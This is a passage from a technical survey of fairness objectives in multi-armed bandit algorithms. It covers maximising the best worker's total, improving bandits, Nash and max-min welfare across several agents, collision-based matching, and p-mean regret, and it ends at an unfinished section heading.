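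The benefit of sharing data depends on how much the groups' options overlap. If all G groups can use the same k arms, the largest regret is of order √(kT/G), so a hundred groups would each have about a tenth of the regret they would have alone. If no two groups share an arm, pooling the data doesn't reduce regret. Between these extremes, groups with much better arms of their own can do little testing for others without incurring high regret themselves. When each group has only a few arms, this testing substantially lowers the worst-case regret only if each arm is open to more than about √T groups, which is 100 groups for a horizon of 10,000 rounds.

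## 2020 to 2023: maximising the largest total

Ozbay and Kamble study a platform that aims to maximise the expected largest total reward of any single worker, regardless of the other workers' totals. This objective is the L^∞ norm applied to rewards. It is the opposite of an egalitarian objective such as minimising the largest regret of any group, which protects whoever does worst.

The motive is commercial. Clients want workers with a high average rating and many ratings, and a worker's total rating reflects both. New workers have no ratings, and the platform has a limited number of jobs for building their records. If later demand will keep only a few of them busy, ratings for the rest are useless. Similarly, an online shop may want one of several near-identical tablet covers to stand out so that customers stop hesitating. *Bandit Labor Training* (Ozbay and Kamble, 2020) had first described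 the rewards as gains in skill, and its conference version, *Training a Single Bandit Arm* (2021), kept that motive.

### The same best plan, a higher cost of learning

A platform that knew the means would give every job to the best worker, whether it was maximising the largest total or the sum. A job with reward x raises the largest total by at most x, so the expected largest total can grow by at most μ* per round, and this plan achieves that rate. The argument requires non-negative rewards. If a single job adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability, its mean is zero, but the expected largest total is 1/2, because when the job subtracts 1, the largest total is the 0 of a second worker who received no job.

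When the means are unknown, jobs given to a worker who does not end up with the largest total add nothing to the objective. In the first example of regret, the 30 jobs that went to B caused an ordinary regret of 6, because B earned 18 from them. Under the new objective that 18 does not count, so the regret is 24.

For fixed means, the lowest achievable regret still grows like log T, but each test of a worse worker now adds μ* to the regret instead of the gap Δ. Counting the tests is not enough to prove this, because a policy could, with small probability, give a worse worker all T jobs. That worker would get the necessary log T jobs on average, and all of them would count toward the largest total. Ozbay and Kamble rule this out by showing that much of the testing must happen early. For instance, a good policy must have done half of it by round √T.

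### The two-arm argument

The worst case is also more expensive. Suppose there are 1,000 jobs, A's mean is 0.6, and B's is either 0.5 or 0.7.

1. Telling the two cases apart takes on the order of 100 jobs. Until then the policy must behave in much the same way in both.
2. In those first 100 or so rounds, it therefore gives a large part of the jobs to A in both cases, or to B in both cases.
3. In one of the two cases that worker is the worse one. If the policy later switches to the better worker, it has wasted those jobs.
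4. If it never switches, it wastes no jobs but loses 0.1 in each of 1,000 rounds, or 100 in all.

Either way, the regret is of order 100, which is T^(2/3).

A rough calculation gives the general rate. With k arms and a gap of Δ, testing takes about k/Δ² pulls, while ignoring the gap adds ΔT to the regret. The two are equal when Δ is (k/T)^(1/3), which gives regret of order k^(1/3)·T^(2/3). When the objective is the sum, each test adds only Δ to the regret, so testing adds k/Δ in total, and the same calculation gives √(kT). With ten workers and 10,000 jobs, the two rates are 1,000 and about 316, ignoring constants.

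### Identical workers

UCB does much worse than the new lower bound when the workers are identical. If k workers always earn a rating of 1, UCB splits the work evenly among them, so the largest total is only T/k. With ten workers, that is 90% below the best value.

This even split does not depend on such regular ratings. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, prove that when two arms have the same mean, each arm's share of UCB's pulls approaches one half. Thompson sampling, however, can produce almost any split. In its standard version for rewards of 0 or 1, if both workers always earn 1 and have had n₁ and n₂ jobs, the first gets the next job with probability (n₁ + 1)/(n₁ + n₂ + 2). A worker who happens to get more of the early jobs is therefore more likely to get later ones, and over a long horizon the first worker's share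 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

| Policy, for two workers who always earn 1 | Expected larger total | Expected smaller total |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | T/2 | T/2 |
| Thompson sampling | about 3T/4 | about T/4 |
| Commit to one worker at the start | T | 0 |

Kalvit and Zeevi count UCB's balance as an advantage, because similar workers expect similar amounts of work.

The problem persists when the workers differ slightly. Ozbay and Kamble prove that UCB's regret still grows in proportion to T when the means are 0.5 and 0.5 + 1/√T. They also prove that any policy whose ordinary regret never exceeds order √T, up to logarithms, has a worst-case regret on the largest total of at least order T^α for every α below 1. Suppose the gap is 0.025 and there are 10,000 rounds. Ignoring the gap could add 250 to ordinary regret, well above √T = 100, so a policy designed for the sum has to identify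 the better arm. That takes on the order of 1,600 pulls of each arm, and the pulls of the worse arm add nothing to the largest total.

### Knowing when to stop

A good policy for the largest total must therefore commit at some point. Plain explore-then-commit already achieves the worst-case rate, apart from a factor of √(log k), if it pulls each arm about (T/k)^(2/3) times before choosing. But it does all of this testing even when one arm is obviously better. Ozbay and Kamble's ADA-ETC (adaptive explore-then-commit) avoids much of it:

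1. Set a limit of τ = (T/k)^(2/3) exploratory pulls per arm, rounded up, and pull every arm once.
2. Give each arm a score: its average reward so far plus √((4/n)·log(T/(k·n^(3/2)))), where n is its number of pulls. At τ pulls, drop the bonus and fix the score at the average.
3. If an arm has had τ pulls and its average is higher than every other arm's score, pull it in all remaining rounds.
4. Otherwise, pull the arm with the highest score and return to step 2.

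With four arms and 1,000 rounds, τ is 40. After 30 pulls the bonus is about 0.24, half the typical UCB bonus of 0.48, so weak arms drop out sooner. The policy never commits to an arm before τ pulls, however good it looks. Waiting leaves time to notice that an arm isn't the best, and the best arm will get most of the pulls anyway.

Ozbay and Kamble prove that ADA-ETC's regret is at most of order k^(1/3)·T^(2/3)·√(log k) in the worst case and grows only like log T when the means are fixed and distinct. The constants are large. For two workers with means of 0.8 and 0.4 and 1,000 jobs, the mean-dependent bound is about 550, out of a best possible total of 800, so simulations are more informative at such horizons.

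The guarantee also covers ordinary regret, which is never higher. Ozbay and Kamble see a use for this in clinical trials that need an accurate estimate for the drug they select. UCB could divide the patients between two nearly equal drugs, while ADA-ETC would give most of them the same one. Kalvit and Zeevi point out that UCB's even split is better for a trial meant to compare the two drugs.

### Simulations and Amazon ratings

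In their main simulations, Ozbay and Kamble ran each policy for 100 to 1,000 rounds on four or eight arms with rewards of 0 or 1. They drew the arms' means at random, either between 0 and 1 or between 0.4 and 0.6, with 200 sets of arms for each range and 50 runs per set. ADA-ETC had the lowest regret, sometimes by very little, and UCB did poorly throughout. Explore-then-commit came close to ADA-ETC when the means were similar or the horizon was short. With eight arms and 100 rounds, for example, ADA-ETC allows only six exploratory pulls per arm, which leaves little room to adapt.

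In separate tests, each with 100 rounds and a fixed gap between the arms, Thompson sampling overtook ADA-ETC as the gap grew. Thompson sampling soon concentrates on an arm that is clearly better, but it has no rule that makes it commit to one of two good arms.

They also used the star ratings of real products on Amazon, with six competing products in each of four categories. A simulated customer's rating was a random draw from the product's published distribution, rescaled so that five stars counted as 1. Each policy ran 100 times at each horizon, again from 100 to 1,000 rounds:

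| Category | Two highest average ratings | Policy with the lowest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Dash cams | 4.39 and 4.37 | ADA-ETC |
| Humidifiers | 4.55 and 4.46 | ADA-ETC |
| Leaf blowers | 4.49 and 4.30 | ADA-ETC |
| Snow shovels | 4.78 and 4.49 | Thompson sampling |

The dash cams show why committing to one option matters. The top two differ by 0.004 on the rescaled range, and even 6,000 ratings of each would leave a standard error as large as that difference. Choosing the slightly worse one for all 1,000 rounds lowers the largest total by about 4, while dividing the customers equally between the two lowers it by about 439, half the best possible total.

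No customers took part, and the draws were independent. Real buyers may be influenced by the ratings they see, and a discount that persuades someone to try a product may also affect the rating. The study compares the policies on realistic averages, but it can't show whether promoting one product helps shoppers or the shop.

### More than one good worker

Most platforms need several good workers. Maximising the average of the m largest totals does not produce them, because the best plan is still to give every job to the best worker. For example, if worker A has a mean reward of 0.8 per job and worker B has 0.6, the average of the two largest totals is 40 when A gets all 100 jobs and 35 when they split the jobs equally.

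Ozbay and Kamble therefore require the platform to choose m different workers in each of T/m periods. The best plan is then to choose the m best workers every period. Their version of ADA-ETC for this problem has regret of order (k − m)^(1/3)·T^(2/3)/m, up to logarithms. When m is at most half of k, their lower bound is smaller by a factor of m^(1/3), and they suspect the upper bound is the correct one. In simulations, their version of ADA-ETC usually did best. A version of UCB beat it at short horizons when the platform needed half of the workers and the workers' means were far apart, but not at longer horizons.

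New workers also keep arriving on a real platform, so Ozbay and Kamble simulated a market that trains them in groups. Choosing the best five of ten workers gives better results than choosing the better worker in each of five pairs. In the simulation, larger groups raised the average total of the chosen workers, but with diminishing gains. Larger groups also make workers wait longer for their first job.

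Maximising the smallest of the m largest totals is another way to avoid concentrating the jobs on one worker, and it needs no rule about distinct workers. The objective is the largest total when m = 1 and max-min when m = k. Ozbay and Kamble leave it for future work and worry that it gives too much weight to the weakest of the chosen workers.

### When practice makes a difference

The forced spreading is necessary only because the model assumes constant average gains, an assumption Ozbay and Kamble themselves doubt for long training. Suppose a worker's skill after n jobs is √n. Giving 100 jobs to one of two workers produces skills of 10 and 0, an average of 5, while dividing the jobs equally gives each worker a skill of about 7.1. With diminishing returns, maximising the average skill of the top two workers is enough to make the platform train both.

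Diminishing returns also make learning harder. In the improving bandits problem, an arm's reward rises each time the policy pulls it, but by smaller and smaller steps. If the reward represents a worker's current skill, the training version of the L^∞ objective measures the largest single reward, which is the final skill of the best-trained worker.

*Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum and Ravichandran, 2024) gives an example with two workers as the arms and no randomness. One worker's skill rises steadily to 1/2 over the first T/2 jobs and then stops. The other's rises at the same rate for all T jobs and reaches 1. The platform cannot tell them apart until one has had more than T/2 jobs, and by then too few jobs remain to raise the other's skill past 1/2. Its best strategy is to pick one at random, which gives an expected final skill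 of 3/4. This loses a quarter of the best value however long the horizon is, whereas with constant average gains the lost fraction shrinks to zero as the horizon grows.

The loss grows with the number of workers. Suppose 100 workers all gain 0.001 skill per job, but 99 of them stop improving at 0.1, after 100 jobs, while the other keeps improving. With 1,000 jobs, the platform can give 100 jobs to at most ten workers, so its chance of finding the exceptional one is at most 10%. The expected final skill of its best worker is then at most 0.19, compared with 1 for a platform that knew whom to train.

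Blum and Ravichandran prove that, for k arms, no policy can guarantee more than a fraction of order 1/√k of the best cumulative reward. They also give a policy that achieves this order if it knows roughly how high the best arm's reward will rise, which we can call M:

1. Choose an untried arm at random.
2. Keep pulling it as long as its reward after n pulls is at least M·n/T.
3. When it falls below this line, return to step 1.

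Because of diminishing returns, the best arm's reward never falls below the line, so the policy never abandons that arm. If M is unknown, the policy can spend half the horizon estimating it, but this loses another factor of order log k. The same results hold for the largest single reward, a goal that the thesis *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) also discusses. ADA-ETC has no equivalent of step 3, so once it has committed, it would go on training a worker who had stopped improving.

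These are worst-case results, in which an adversary picks the learning curves to suit the horizon. The guarantee improves when rewards rise faster early on. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2025) proves a factor of order k^(α/(α+1)), where α = 1 corresponds to the straight line above and a smaller α to a curve that rises sooner. For 100 arms, ignoring constants, the factor falls from 10 at α = 1 to about 4.6 at α = 1/2. According to *Prior-Free Competitive Ratios for Improving Bandits* (2026), a policy can do without advance knowledge of the scale of the rewards, their curvature or the horizon, but not of all three together if the rewards are noisy. This restriction matters for platforms because ratings are noisy.

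### Late bloomers

Practice also matters for fairness, because a worker's low reward may reflect a lack of opportunity. Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Disparity while Maximizing Reward*, object to comparing people only by their current performance, because this favours those who are good early and holds back late bloomers who would overtake them with more practice.

Their policy does not require the horizon as an input. For each arm, it computes an optimistic forecast by adding the rewards the arm has produced so far to what it would produce if it kept improving at its current rate until it had as many pulls as the most-pulled arm. The policy then pulls the arm with the highest forecast. It eventually returns to any arm that is still improving, so every arm comes arbitrarily close to its full potential. The policy does this only to increase the total reward and has no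 fairness rule.

Patil and colleagues prove that, with k workers, their policy gets at least 1/(32k) of the best cumulative reward, which is only 1/320 for ten workers. No deterministic policy can guarantee more than 2/k, and taking turns can get as little as 2/k². A guarantee that holds only eventually may also come too late for a worker who leaves after a few months.

### Exponents between 0 and 1

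Ozbay and Kamble warn against applying their objective too widely. Many students who train for the mathematics olympiad but don't make the team go on to become influential researchers, so a programme that trained only the likely winners would lose something of value. For such cases they suggest maximising the L^p norm of the totals with p between 0 and 1. They leave open how the lowest achievable regret changes with p, both for fixed means and in the worst case.

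No paper up to late 2026 appears to answer this question in full. Sarkar and colleagues give a tight result for power means with negative exponents, but they apply the mean to the expected rewards of successive rounds. *Online Generalized-Mean Welfare Maximization* (2026) achieves near-optimal regret for power means by learning from samples, and *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) does so for a broad class of welfare functions under partial feedback. *Bandit Max-Min Fair Allocation* considers only the minimum. *Bandits with Global Convex Constraints and Objective* comes closer by extending UCB to concave objectives. However, its guarantee depends on how steep the objective is, and for these exponents the slope grows without bound near zero.

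Existing results settle much of the case p > 1. The best plan and its value are the same for every L^p norm with p ≥ 1, and the norm is never smaller than the largest total, so ADA-ETC's guarantee holds for all of these exponents. UCB's even split between two identical arms loses a fixed fraction of the best value at every p > 1 (29% at p = 2).

When p is between 0 and 1 and the means are fixed and positive, the problem looks easy. In the earlier example with p = 1/2, misplacing 10 of 300 jobs lowered the power mean of the totals by about 0.11. Misplacing 100 of 30,000 jobs lowers it by the same amount, and random ratings cause errors that grow at about this rate, in proportion to √T. This rough calculation suggests that the summed regret need not grow with the horizon. Berthet and Perchet's bound for smooth, curved objectives is of order log² T when summed, which is consistent with this.

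The worst case is harder. At p = 0.9, workers with means of 0.8 and 0.4 should get jobs in the ratio 512 to 1. With a few hundred jobs, the platform's problem is then almost the same as maximising the sum, where regret can be of order √(kT). The advantage of a curved objective appears only at much longer horizons. A full answer would require finding how long those horizons must be for every exponent and every set of means, including means close to zero.

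## 2020 to 2026: choices that pay several people at once

Two colleagues share an office radio with two stations. One gets a reward of 1 from every hour of the first station and nothing from the second, and the other has the opposite taste. Whichever station they settle on, one of them ends with nothing. They can avoid this by alternating, or by tossing a coin every hour:

| Rule | Expected rewards in a given hour | Product in each hour | Expected totals after T hours |
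|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first station | 1 and 0 | 0 | T and 0 |
| Alternate | 1 and 0, then 0 and 1 | 0 | T/2 and T/2 |
| Coin toss every hour | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/4 | T/2 and T/2 |

The colleagues would probably prefer alternating, which gives each exactly half the hours. But most bandit research on such choices multiplies people's expected rewards within each round and then adds the products. By that measure, alternating is as bad as never changing the station, because in every hour one person is certain to get nothing. If the expected totals are multiplied instead, alternating does as well as flipping a coin.

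A good score on the per-round measure guarantees good totals. If the average product is within 5% of the best possible, the geometric mean of people's expected totals is also within 5% of its best value. But the per-round measure is stricter than necessary, since it rules out fixed schedules that share the rounds fairly.

### Learning a fair lottery

Hossain and colleagues introduced the per-round measure to bandits in 2021. In each round of their model, the learner chooses a lottery over the k arms and draws an arm from it. The pull gives each of N people an independent reward between 0 and 1, and the learner sees all N rewards. Regret is the product of the N people's expected rewards under the best lottery minus the same product under the chosen lottery, summed over the rounds.

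One argument for the product here is that no group could make all its members better off by controlling only its proportional share of the pulls. Suppose a group with 40% of the people controlled 40% of the pulls, and every member did better than under the lottery that maximizes the product. If the group controlled all the pulls and divided them among the arms in the same way, each member would get more than 2.5 times their reward under that lottery. The members' ratios alone would then add up to more than N, which Kelly's test for proportional fairness rules out. In the example with ten people, the four who like the first arm get exactly what they could get with their own 40% of the pulls.

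Hossain and colleagues adapt three standard algorithms:

- Explore-first pulls every arm equally often, computes the lottery with the highest estimated product, and uses it from then on.
- Epsilon-greedy uses the best estimated lottery from the start but reserves a shrinking fraction of rounds for exploration, so it does not need to know the horizon.
- UCB adds a bonus to each lottery's estimated product. The bonus is larger if the lottery favours arms with few pulls.

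Their analysis uses the fact that a product of numbers between 0 and 1 changes by at most the sum of the changes in its factors. Errors in N estimates can therefore change the product by up to N times as much as a single error. But errors for different people are independent and partly cancel, which gives a better bound when there are more people than arms.

The first two algorithms are easy to run because the logarithm of the product is concave, which lets standard methods find the best lottery quickly. UCB has a better regret bound, but its bonus removes this concavity, and Hossain and colleagues knew of no efficient way to compute its choice.

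### Better bounds on a very small product

Jones, Nguyen and Nguyen (2023), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret*, solve this problem by moving the bonus to each person's estimated reward from each arm. They cap the result at 1 and maximise the product. The logarithm of the product stays concave, and the regret bound improves.

The improvement comes from treating two kinds of rounds separately. If many people's expected rewards are well below 1, the product is so close to zero that the round adds almost nothing to the regret. In the remaining rounds, most expected rewards are close to 1, so rewards vary little and a few samples give precise estimates. Jones and colleagues also describe a second algorithm with a better bound over long horizons but no known efficient implementation.

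The last column applies the bounds to ten people, two arms and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Algorithm | Order of the summed regret | Efficient? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-first and epsilon-greedy | (Nk·min(N, k))^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | Yes | 34,200 |
| UCB (2021) | k·√(NT·min(N, k)) | Not known | 8,900 |
| Jones and colleagues, first algorithm | √(NkT) + Nk | Yes | 4,500 |
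| Jones and colleagues, second algorithm | √(kT) + N²k | Not known | 1,600 |

Over a million rounds, none of these four bounds is low enough to rule out a policy that gives some people nothing. In the example with four people on one side and six on the other, the best lottery has a product of 0.4⁴ × 0.6⁶, or about 0.0012. A policy that always pulls the second arm gives the four people nothing, so its product is zero and its regret over a million rounds is about 1,200.

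The same problem affects how to read the experiments of Jones and colleagues. They compared their efficient algorithm with the 2021 version of UCB on randomly drawn means, which averaged about 0.96, with rewards of 0 or 1. They tuned the size of the bonus for both algorithms. After 500,000 rounds the average results were as follows:

| People and arms | Best product per round | Regret, new algorithm | Regret, 2021 UCB | Regret as a share of the best value |
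|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 0.943 | 1,806 | 1,832 | 0.4% and 0.4% |
| 20 and 4 | 0.635 | 15,322 | 21,655 | 4.8% and 6.8% |
| 80 and 8 | 0.081 | 9,966 | 12,874 | 25% and 32% |

Regret is lower with 80 people than with 20, but it is a much larger share of the best achievable value. Even so, with 80 people, a 25% lower product corresponds to a loss of only about 0.4% per person. The new algorithm did better in the long run at every problem size. In the smallest problem, it trailed for roughly the first 25,000 rounds because it chooses arms uniformly until its capped estimates fall below 1. The mean rewards are so high that almost everyone likes almost every arm, so the tests provide little evidence about cases where people's preferences really conflict.

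Taking the N-th root of the product gives the geometric mean, which does not shrink as people join. For this version, Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024), in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multiagent Social Welfare Optimization*, prove that the lowest achievable regret over T rounds grows like T^((N−1)/N), which is faster than √T for more than two people. To see why, suppose there are two arms and everyone except one person always gets 1 from both. The last person gets 1 with probability 1/T from one arm and always gets 0 from the other. The learner has a good chance of never seeing that reward in T rounds, so it cannot tell which arm is better. The best geometric mean is T^(−1/N) per round, and for at least one of the two possible better arms the learner loses a fixed fraction of this each round, which adds up to order T^((N−1)/N). With the product, the best value in this example is 1/T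 per round, so the regret could never exceed 1.

With ten people, halving the regret per round in this worst case takes about a thousand times as many rounds. The rate is this slow because of someone who can barely gain from any arm. Whether a planner should worry about that person depends on whether a reward of 1/T matters.

### Rewards with several components

In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits*, Wang and Xu (2026) treat each reward as several scores rather than one, such as speed and reliability, and people weight these scores differently. Each person also chooses their own arm and can share information with only some of the others, through connections that change randomly between rounds.

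The first of two algorithms searches for arms that no other arm beats on every component, and its summed regret is at most of order √T. The second maximises the product of people's weighted rewards. Each person calculates what a pull would have been worth to the others, using the others' weights, and averages these figures with their neighbours' figures. The regret bound for this algorithm is of order T^(3/4).

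Wang and Xu attribute the gap between the two rates to fairness. The bounds don't prove this, since both are upper limits and a better algorithm might close the gap. Hossain and colleagues had already reached order √T for the product when a single planner sees everything, so the slower rate may come from limited communication or from the method.

### Players who collide

When phones share a set of radio channels, each phone uses one channel at a time, and two phones on the same channel block each other. *My Fair Bandit* (Bistritz, Baharav and colleagues, 2020) studies N players and at least N arms, where each player has their own mean reward for each arm. Players who pick the same arm in a round all get zero. The players agree on a procedure beforehand but cannot communicate afterwards, and each sees only their own rewards.

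The goal is to match players to arms so that the worst-off player's expected reward is as high as possible. This is harder to coordinate than maximising the sum of rewards, which usually has a single best matching. Max-min often has several, and the players have to settle on the same one.

Their algorithm searches for a matching in which everyone gets at least some threshold γ, and raises γ after each success. It works in epochs with four phases:

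1. Everyone picks arms at random and updates their estimates.
2. Each player picks a random arm that seems worth at least γ. A player who does not collide stays there, and a player who collides picks again.
3. Players who are still colliding try every arm in turn, while the others stay put. A collision in this phase tells everyone that the search failed. If nobody collides, all players raise γ by the same amount.
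4. Everyone plays the best matching found recently.

The last phase gets a third longer in each epoch, so searching takes up a shrinking share of the total time. From time to time the players reset γ to zero, in case early errors led them to a threshold they cannot reach. The summed regret is of order (k + log log T)·log T, close to the lower bound of order log T.

Bistritz and colleagues simulated a game with four players and four arms 100 times. Of the 24 possible matchings, one gives every player 0.5, and the others give the worst-off player 0.25 or 0.1. The players found the best matching by the end of the third epoch in every run. The matching with the highest total reward reaches 2.15 but leaves someone with 0.25. The best matching totals 2.0, so it lowers the total by 7% and doubles the lowest reward. In a game with ten players, only 136 of about 3.6 million matchings were optimal,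 and the players found one by the sixth epoch. The noise in these games was small, at most 0.05 either way, and the simulated players used much narrower confidence intervals than those in the proof.

The bound also omits a large constant, which includes the time random picking takes to produce a matching. Leshem (2023) points out in *Near-Optimal Privacy-Preserving Learning for Max-Min Fair Multi-Agent Bandits* that the random search can pass through (2k)^N states, about ten trillion for ten players and ten arms. A 2021 sequel to *My Fair Bandit* proved that regret stays bounded if the players know the best achievable minimum in advance, but it used the same search.

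Leshem replaces the random search with an auction in which no player reveals a reward or an estimate. The players first use collisions to assign themselves an order. To test a threshold, they take turns bidding for arms that seem good enough to them, and collisions show when two of them want the same arm. Ten players need at most 910 rounds to find out whether everyone can have an acceptable arm. Each test halves the range in which the highest feasible threshold can lie.

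The regret now grows with the cube of the number of players instead of exponentially, and it still grows only slightly faster than log T over T rounds. In a ten-player game from the 2021 sequel, the median regret of Leshem's algorithm after six million rounds was about 140,000, compared with about 500,000 for the earlier algorithm. The theorem does not cover this test because the rewards had no upper limit. In other simulations, the method worked with up to 128 players.

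### Taking turns with the best arms

Repeating the best matching every round can be unfair. *Bandit Max-Min Fair Allocation* describes two people and two items, one of which is worth much more to both. Suppose the values are 1 and 0.1. Every matching leaves someone with 0.1, so always giving the same person the worse item satisfies the per-round objective. If they swap every round, both average 0.55.

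*Stochastic Bandits for Egalitarian Assignment* (Lim, Tan and Soh, 2024) applies max-min to people's expected total rewards instead. In each round, a central planner assigns N users to distinct arms, for instance passengers to drivers or computing jobs to servers. There are more arms than users, and each arm has the same mean reward for every user.

Because everyone agrees on which arms are good, the best plan is to rotate the users among the N best arms. With two passengers and three drivers whose mean rewards are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, each passenger averages 0.8. Fairness does not reduce the total reward here, since a planner who maximised the sum would use the same two drivers.

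The EgalUCB policy divides the horizon into blocks of N rounds. At the start of each block it picks the N arms with the highest UCB scores, and during the block every user gets each of them once. All users therefore have the same expected total, whatever the means turn out to be, and the planner only has to learn which arms are best. Lim and colleagues prove that the summed regret is at most of order

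√((k − N)·T·log T / N).

If there are as many arms as users, the regret is zero because there is nothing to choose. The lower bound is of order √((k − N)·T)/N when there are at least twice as many arms as users. For 100 users, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 10, ignoring the logarithm.

An experiment suggests that the lower bound is closer to the truth. Lim and colleagues varied the number of users, N, from 2 to 256, with 1,024 arms and about 262,000 rounds, and regret fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, as in the lower bound. They also ran EgalUCB for 150,000 rounds on records from 100 Google machines, with 5 to 25 users, and on ratings of 500 films, with 10 to 50 users. In both cases, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds. They did not compare EgalUCB with other policies, and the film test assumes that viewers keep rating the same films however often they see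 them.

### A weight that shrinks as a person's total grows

Rotation works less well when people have different tastes. *Bandit Max-Min Fair Allocation* considers a subscription service that lends m items, such as clothes and watches, to n people in every round. Each item goes to one person, and a person may get several items or none. The service learns an item's value only for the person who received it. The aim is to maximise the expected value of the smallest total reward any person accumulates over the rounds.

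The benchmark is the best sequence of allocations that someone who knew the mean values could choose, rather than a single allocation repeated every round. This matters most when there are fewer items than people, because any fixed allocation then leaves somebody with nothing, while rotating the items can give everyone something.

After giving every person all the items once, the algorithm repeats these steps:

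1. For each person and item, compute an upper estimate of the item's mean value to that person.
2. Give each person the weight (1 − ε)^(total/m), where the total adds up the estimated values of everything they have received since the initial rounds.
3. Give each item to the person for whom weight times estimated value is highest, and update the estimates.

Suppose the items are a coat, worth 1 to Ann and 0.1 to Ben, and a watch, worth 0.1 to Ann and 1 to Ben. With 10,000 rounds, the recommended ε is about 0.09. If the estimates are correct, Ann gets the coat and Ben gets the watch, and both average 1 per round. Ben would get the coat as well only if Ann's total were about 48 higher than his. Under a simpler rule that gives both items to whoever is behind, each would average only 0.55.

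If Ann and Ben both value the coat at 1 and the watch at 0.1, whoever has the lower total gets both items. They therefore take turns getting the pair and average 0.55 each, which is the best possible in this case.

We can see why this works by tracking the sum of everyone's weights. P is the largest expected reward per round that a lottery over allocations can guarantee everyone.

1. The sum starts at n. A person who gets a reward of x in a round loses at least a fraction εx/m of their weight.
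2. The algorithm picks the allocation that maximises the weighted rewards. The best lottery would give everyone at least P, so the sum falls by at least a fraction εP/m per round.
3. After T rounds the sum is at most about n·e^(−εPT/m). The worst-off person's weight is part of this sum, so it cannot be larger.
4. A small weight means a large total. Taking logarithms, the smallest total is at least about PT − (m/ε)·log n, minus an error of at most ε times that total.

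A larger ε reduces the first loss and increases the second. Balancing them gives a loss of order m·√(T·log n / n), and learning the values adds a term of order m·√(T·log(mnT)). For long horizons, a different ε gives a total regret of order

(m/n)·√T·log T + m·√(T·log(mnT)).

The lower bound is of order m√T/n. The paper describes the gap as logarithmic in T, which is correct for a fixed number of people, but the second term is also larger by a factor of n, so there is a lot of room for improvement with 100 subscribers. The horizon T must also be at least e^(2m/P), which is about 485 million rounds for ten items and P = 1. The bound from the four steps applies to much shorter horizons.

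The weights use estimated values, so the algorithm does not immediately compensate someone who has had bad luck with an item. The rule that gives each job to the worker with the lowest total does compensate immediately, but it works only because each job pays a single worker.

### Guaranteed shares for people

*Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* (Manupriya, Himanshu and colleagues, 2025) returns to the setting where one pull rewards everyone. Under the objectives considered so far, a formula determines how much each person gets. Here, the planner chooses what percentage to guarantee each person of the expected reward they would get if the planner always pulled their favourite arm. Subject to these guarantees, the planner maximises the sum of everyone's rewards.

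If the two colleagues with the radio are promised one third and two thirds, the planner gives the first station a third of the hours. Nash welfare would split the hours equally, which would break the second promise. In the example with ten people, guaranteeing everyone 40% gives the same lottery as Nash welfare, and guaranteeing everyone 50% gives the max-min solution.

The guarantees cannot always be met. If each colleague is promised 60%, they need 120 out of every 100 hours. Manupriya and colleagues give two conditions, either of which is enough to make the guarantees feasible:

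- The percentages add up to at most 100%. The planner can then reserve each person's percentage of the pulls for that person's favourite arm.
- Nobody is promised more than 1/k, where k is the number of arms. Pulling all arms equally often then satisfies everyone.

These conditions are stricter than some cases require. For example, if everyone has the same favourite arm, the planner can promise each person 100%. A planner who does not yet know people's tastes can safely make promises that satisfy either condition, but most of these promises must be small when there are many people and many arms.

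The RewardFairUCB algorithm first pulls each arm about √T times. In every later round, it uses upper estimates of the rewards to find the lottery with the highest sum among those that pass a lenient check of the guarantees. The check compares the upper estimate of what each person would get with the lower estimate of what they could have had. The best fair lottery therefore almost always passes, which keeps the sum high, but some lotteries that break the guarantees also pass.

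The regret bounds reflect this choice. The sum falls short of the best fair lottery's by order √T, up to logarithms, which is the best possible rate. The shortfalls from the guarantees, added up over people and rounds, are at most of order T^(3/4), while the proven lower bound is only of order √T. Both results assume that the guarantees are feasible. If two people with incompatible favourites are each promised 60% of their favourite, the lenient check may pass at first, but no lottery satisfies it once the estimates are precise, and someone has to decide which promise to reduce.

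The shortfalls also give no credit for earlier rounds, so if both colleagues are promised half, alternating the stations breaks a promise every hour.

In a simulation with four people, three arms and a guarantee of 30% each, Manupriya and colleagues ran each policy 100 times for 100,000 rounds. They also used film ratings from 6,039 people, with 18 genres as the arms and a guarantee of 1/18, or about 5.6%, for each person. RewardFairUCB had the lowest regret on the sum in both tests, but two simpler methods came closer to meeting the guarantees: an explore-first policy and a heuristic that gives extra weight to people whose guarantees are hard to meet. A planner who treats the guarantees as commitments would therefore have done better with one of these.

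## 2022 to 2026: when every round serves a different person

Two colleagues who share a radio for a thousand hours can make up for a bad hour later, but a patient in a clinical trial usually gets only one treatment. Barman and colleagues therefore count each of the T patients as a separate recipient. Since 2022, a series of papers has worked out how much harder it is to learn which drug is best when the objective penalises poor prospects for any single patient.

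### Nash regret and p-mean regret

Let m_t be the expected reward of patient t, calculated before the trial starts. It averages over everything still uncertain at that point, including how earlier patients will respond and any random choices the policy will make. If the hospital knew the best drug, all T expected rewards would equal μ*. Nash regret is how far their geometric mean falls short of this:

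μ* − (m_1 · m_2 · … · m_T)^(1/T).

Krishna, John and colleagues (2024), in *p-Mean Regret for Stochastic Bandits*, replaced the geometric mean with the p-mean to define p-mean regret. In their example, a government programme installs one of several types of solar panel for a new household each round. At p = 1, p-mean regret is ordinary regret per round, and it never decreases as p falls.

Suppose one drug works for 80% of patients and another for 10%, and about 50 of 1,000 patients get the worse one. The regret per round depends on the exponent and on how the hospital picks those patients:

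| Exponent p | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first 50 patients get the worse drug | 0.035 | 0.079 | 0.207 | 0.407 | 0.700 |
| Every patient has a 5% chance of getting it | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.035 |

In the second row, every patient has an expected reward of 0.765, so the exponent makes no difference. Random assignment therefore removes the whole penalty for unfairness, although just as many patients get the worse drug.

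### How UCB fails

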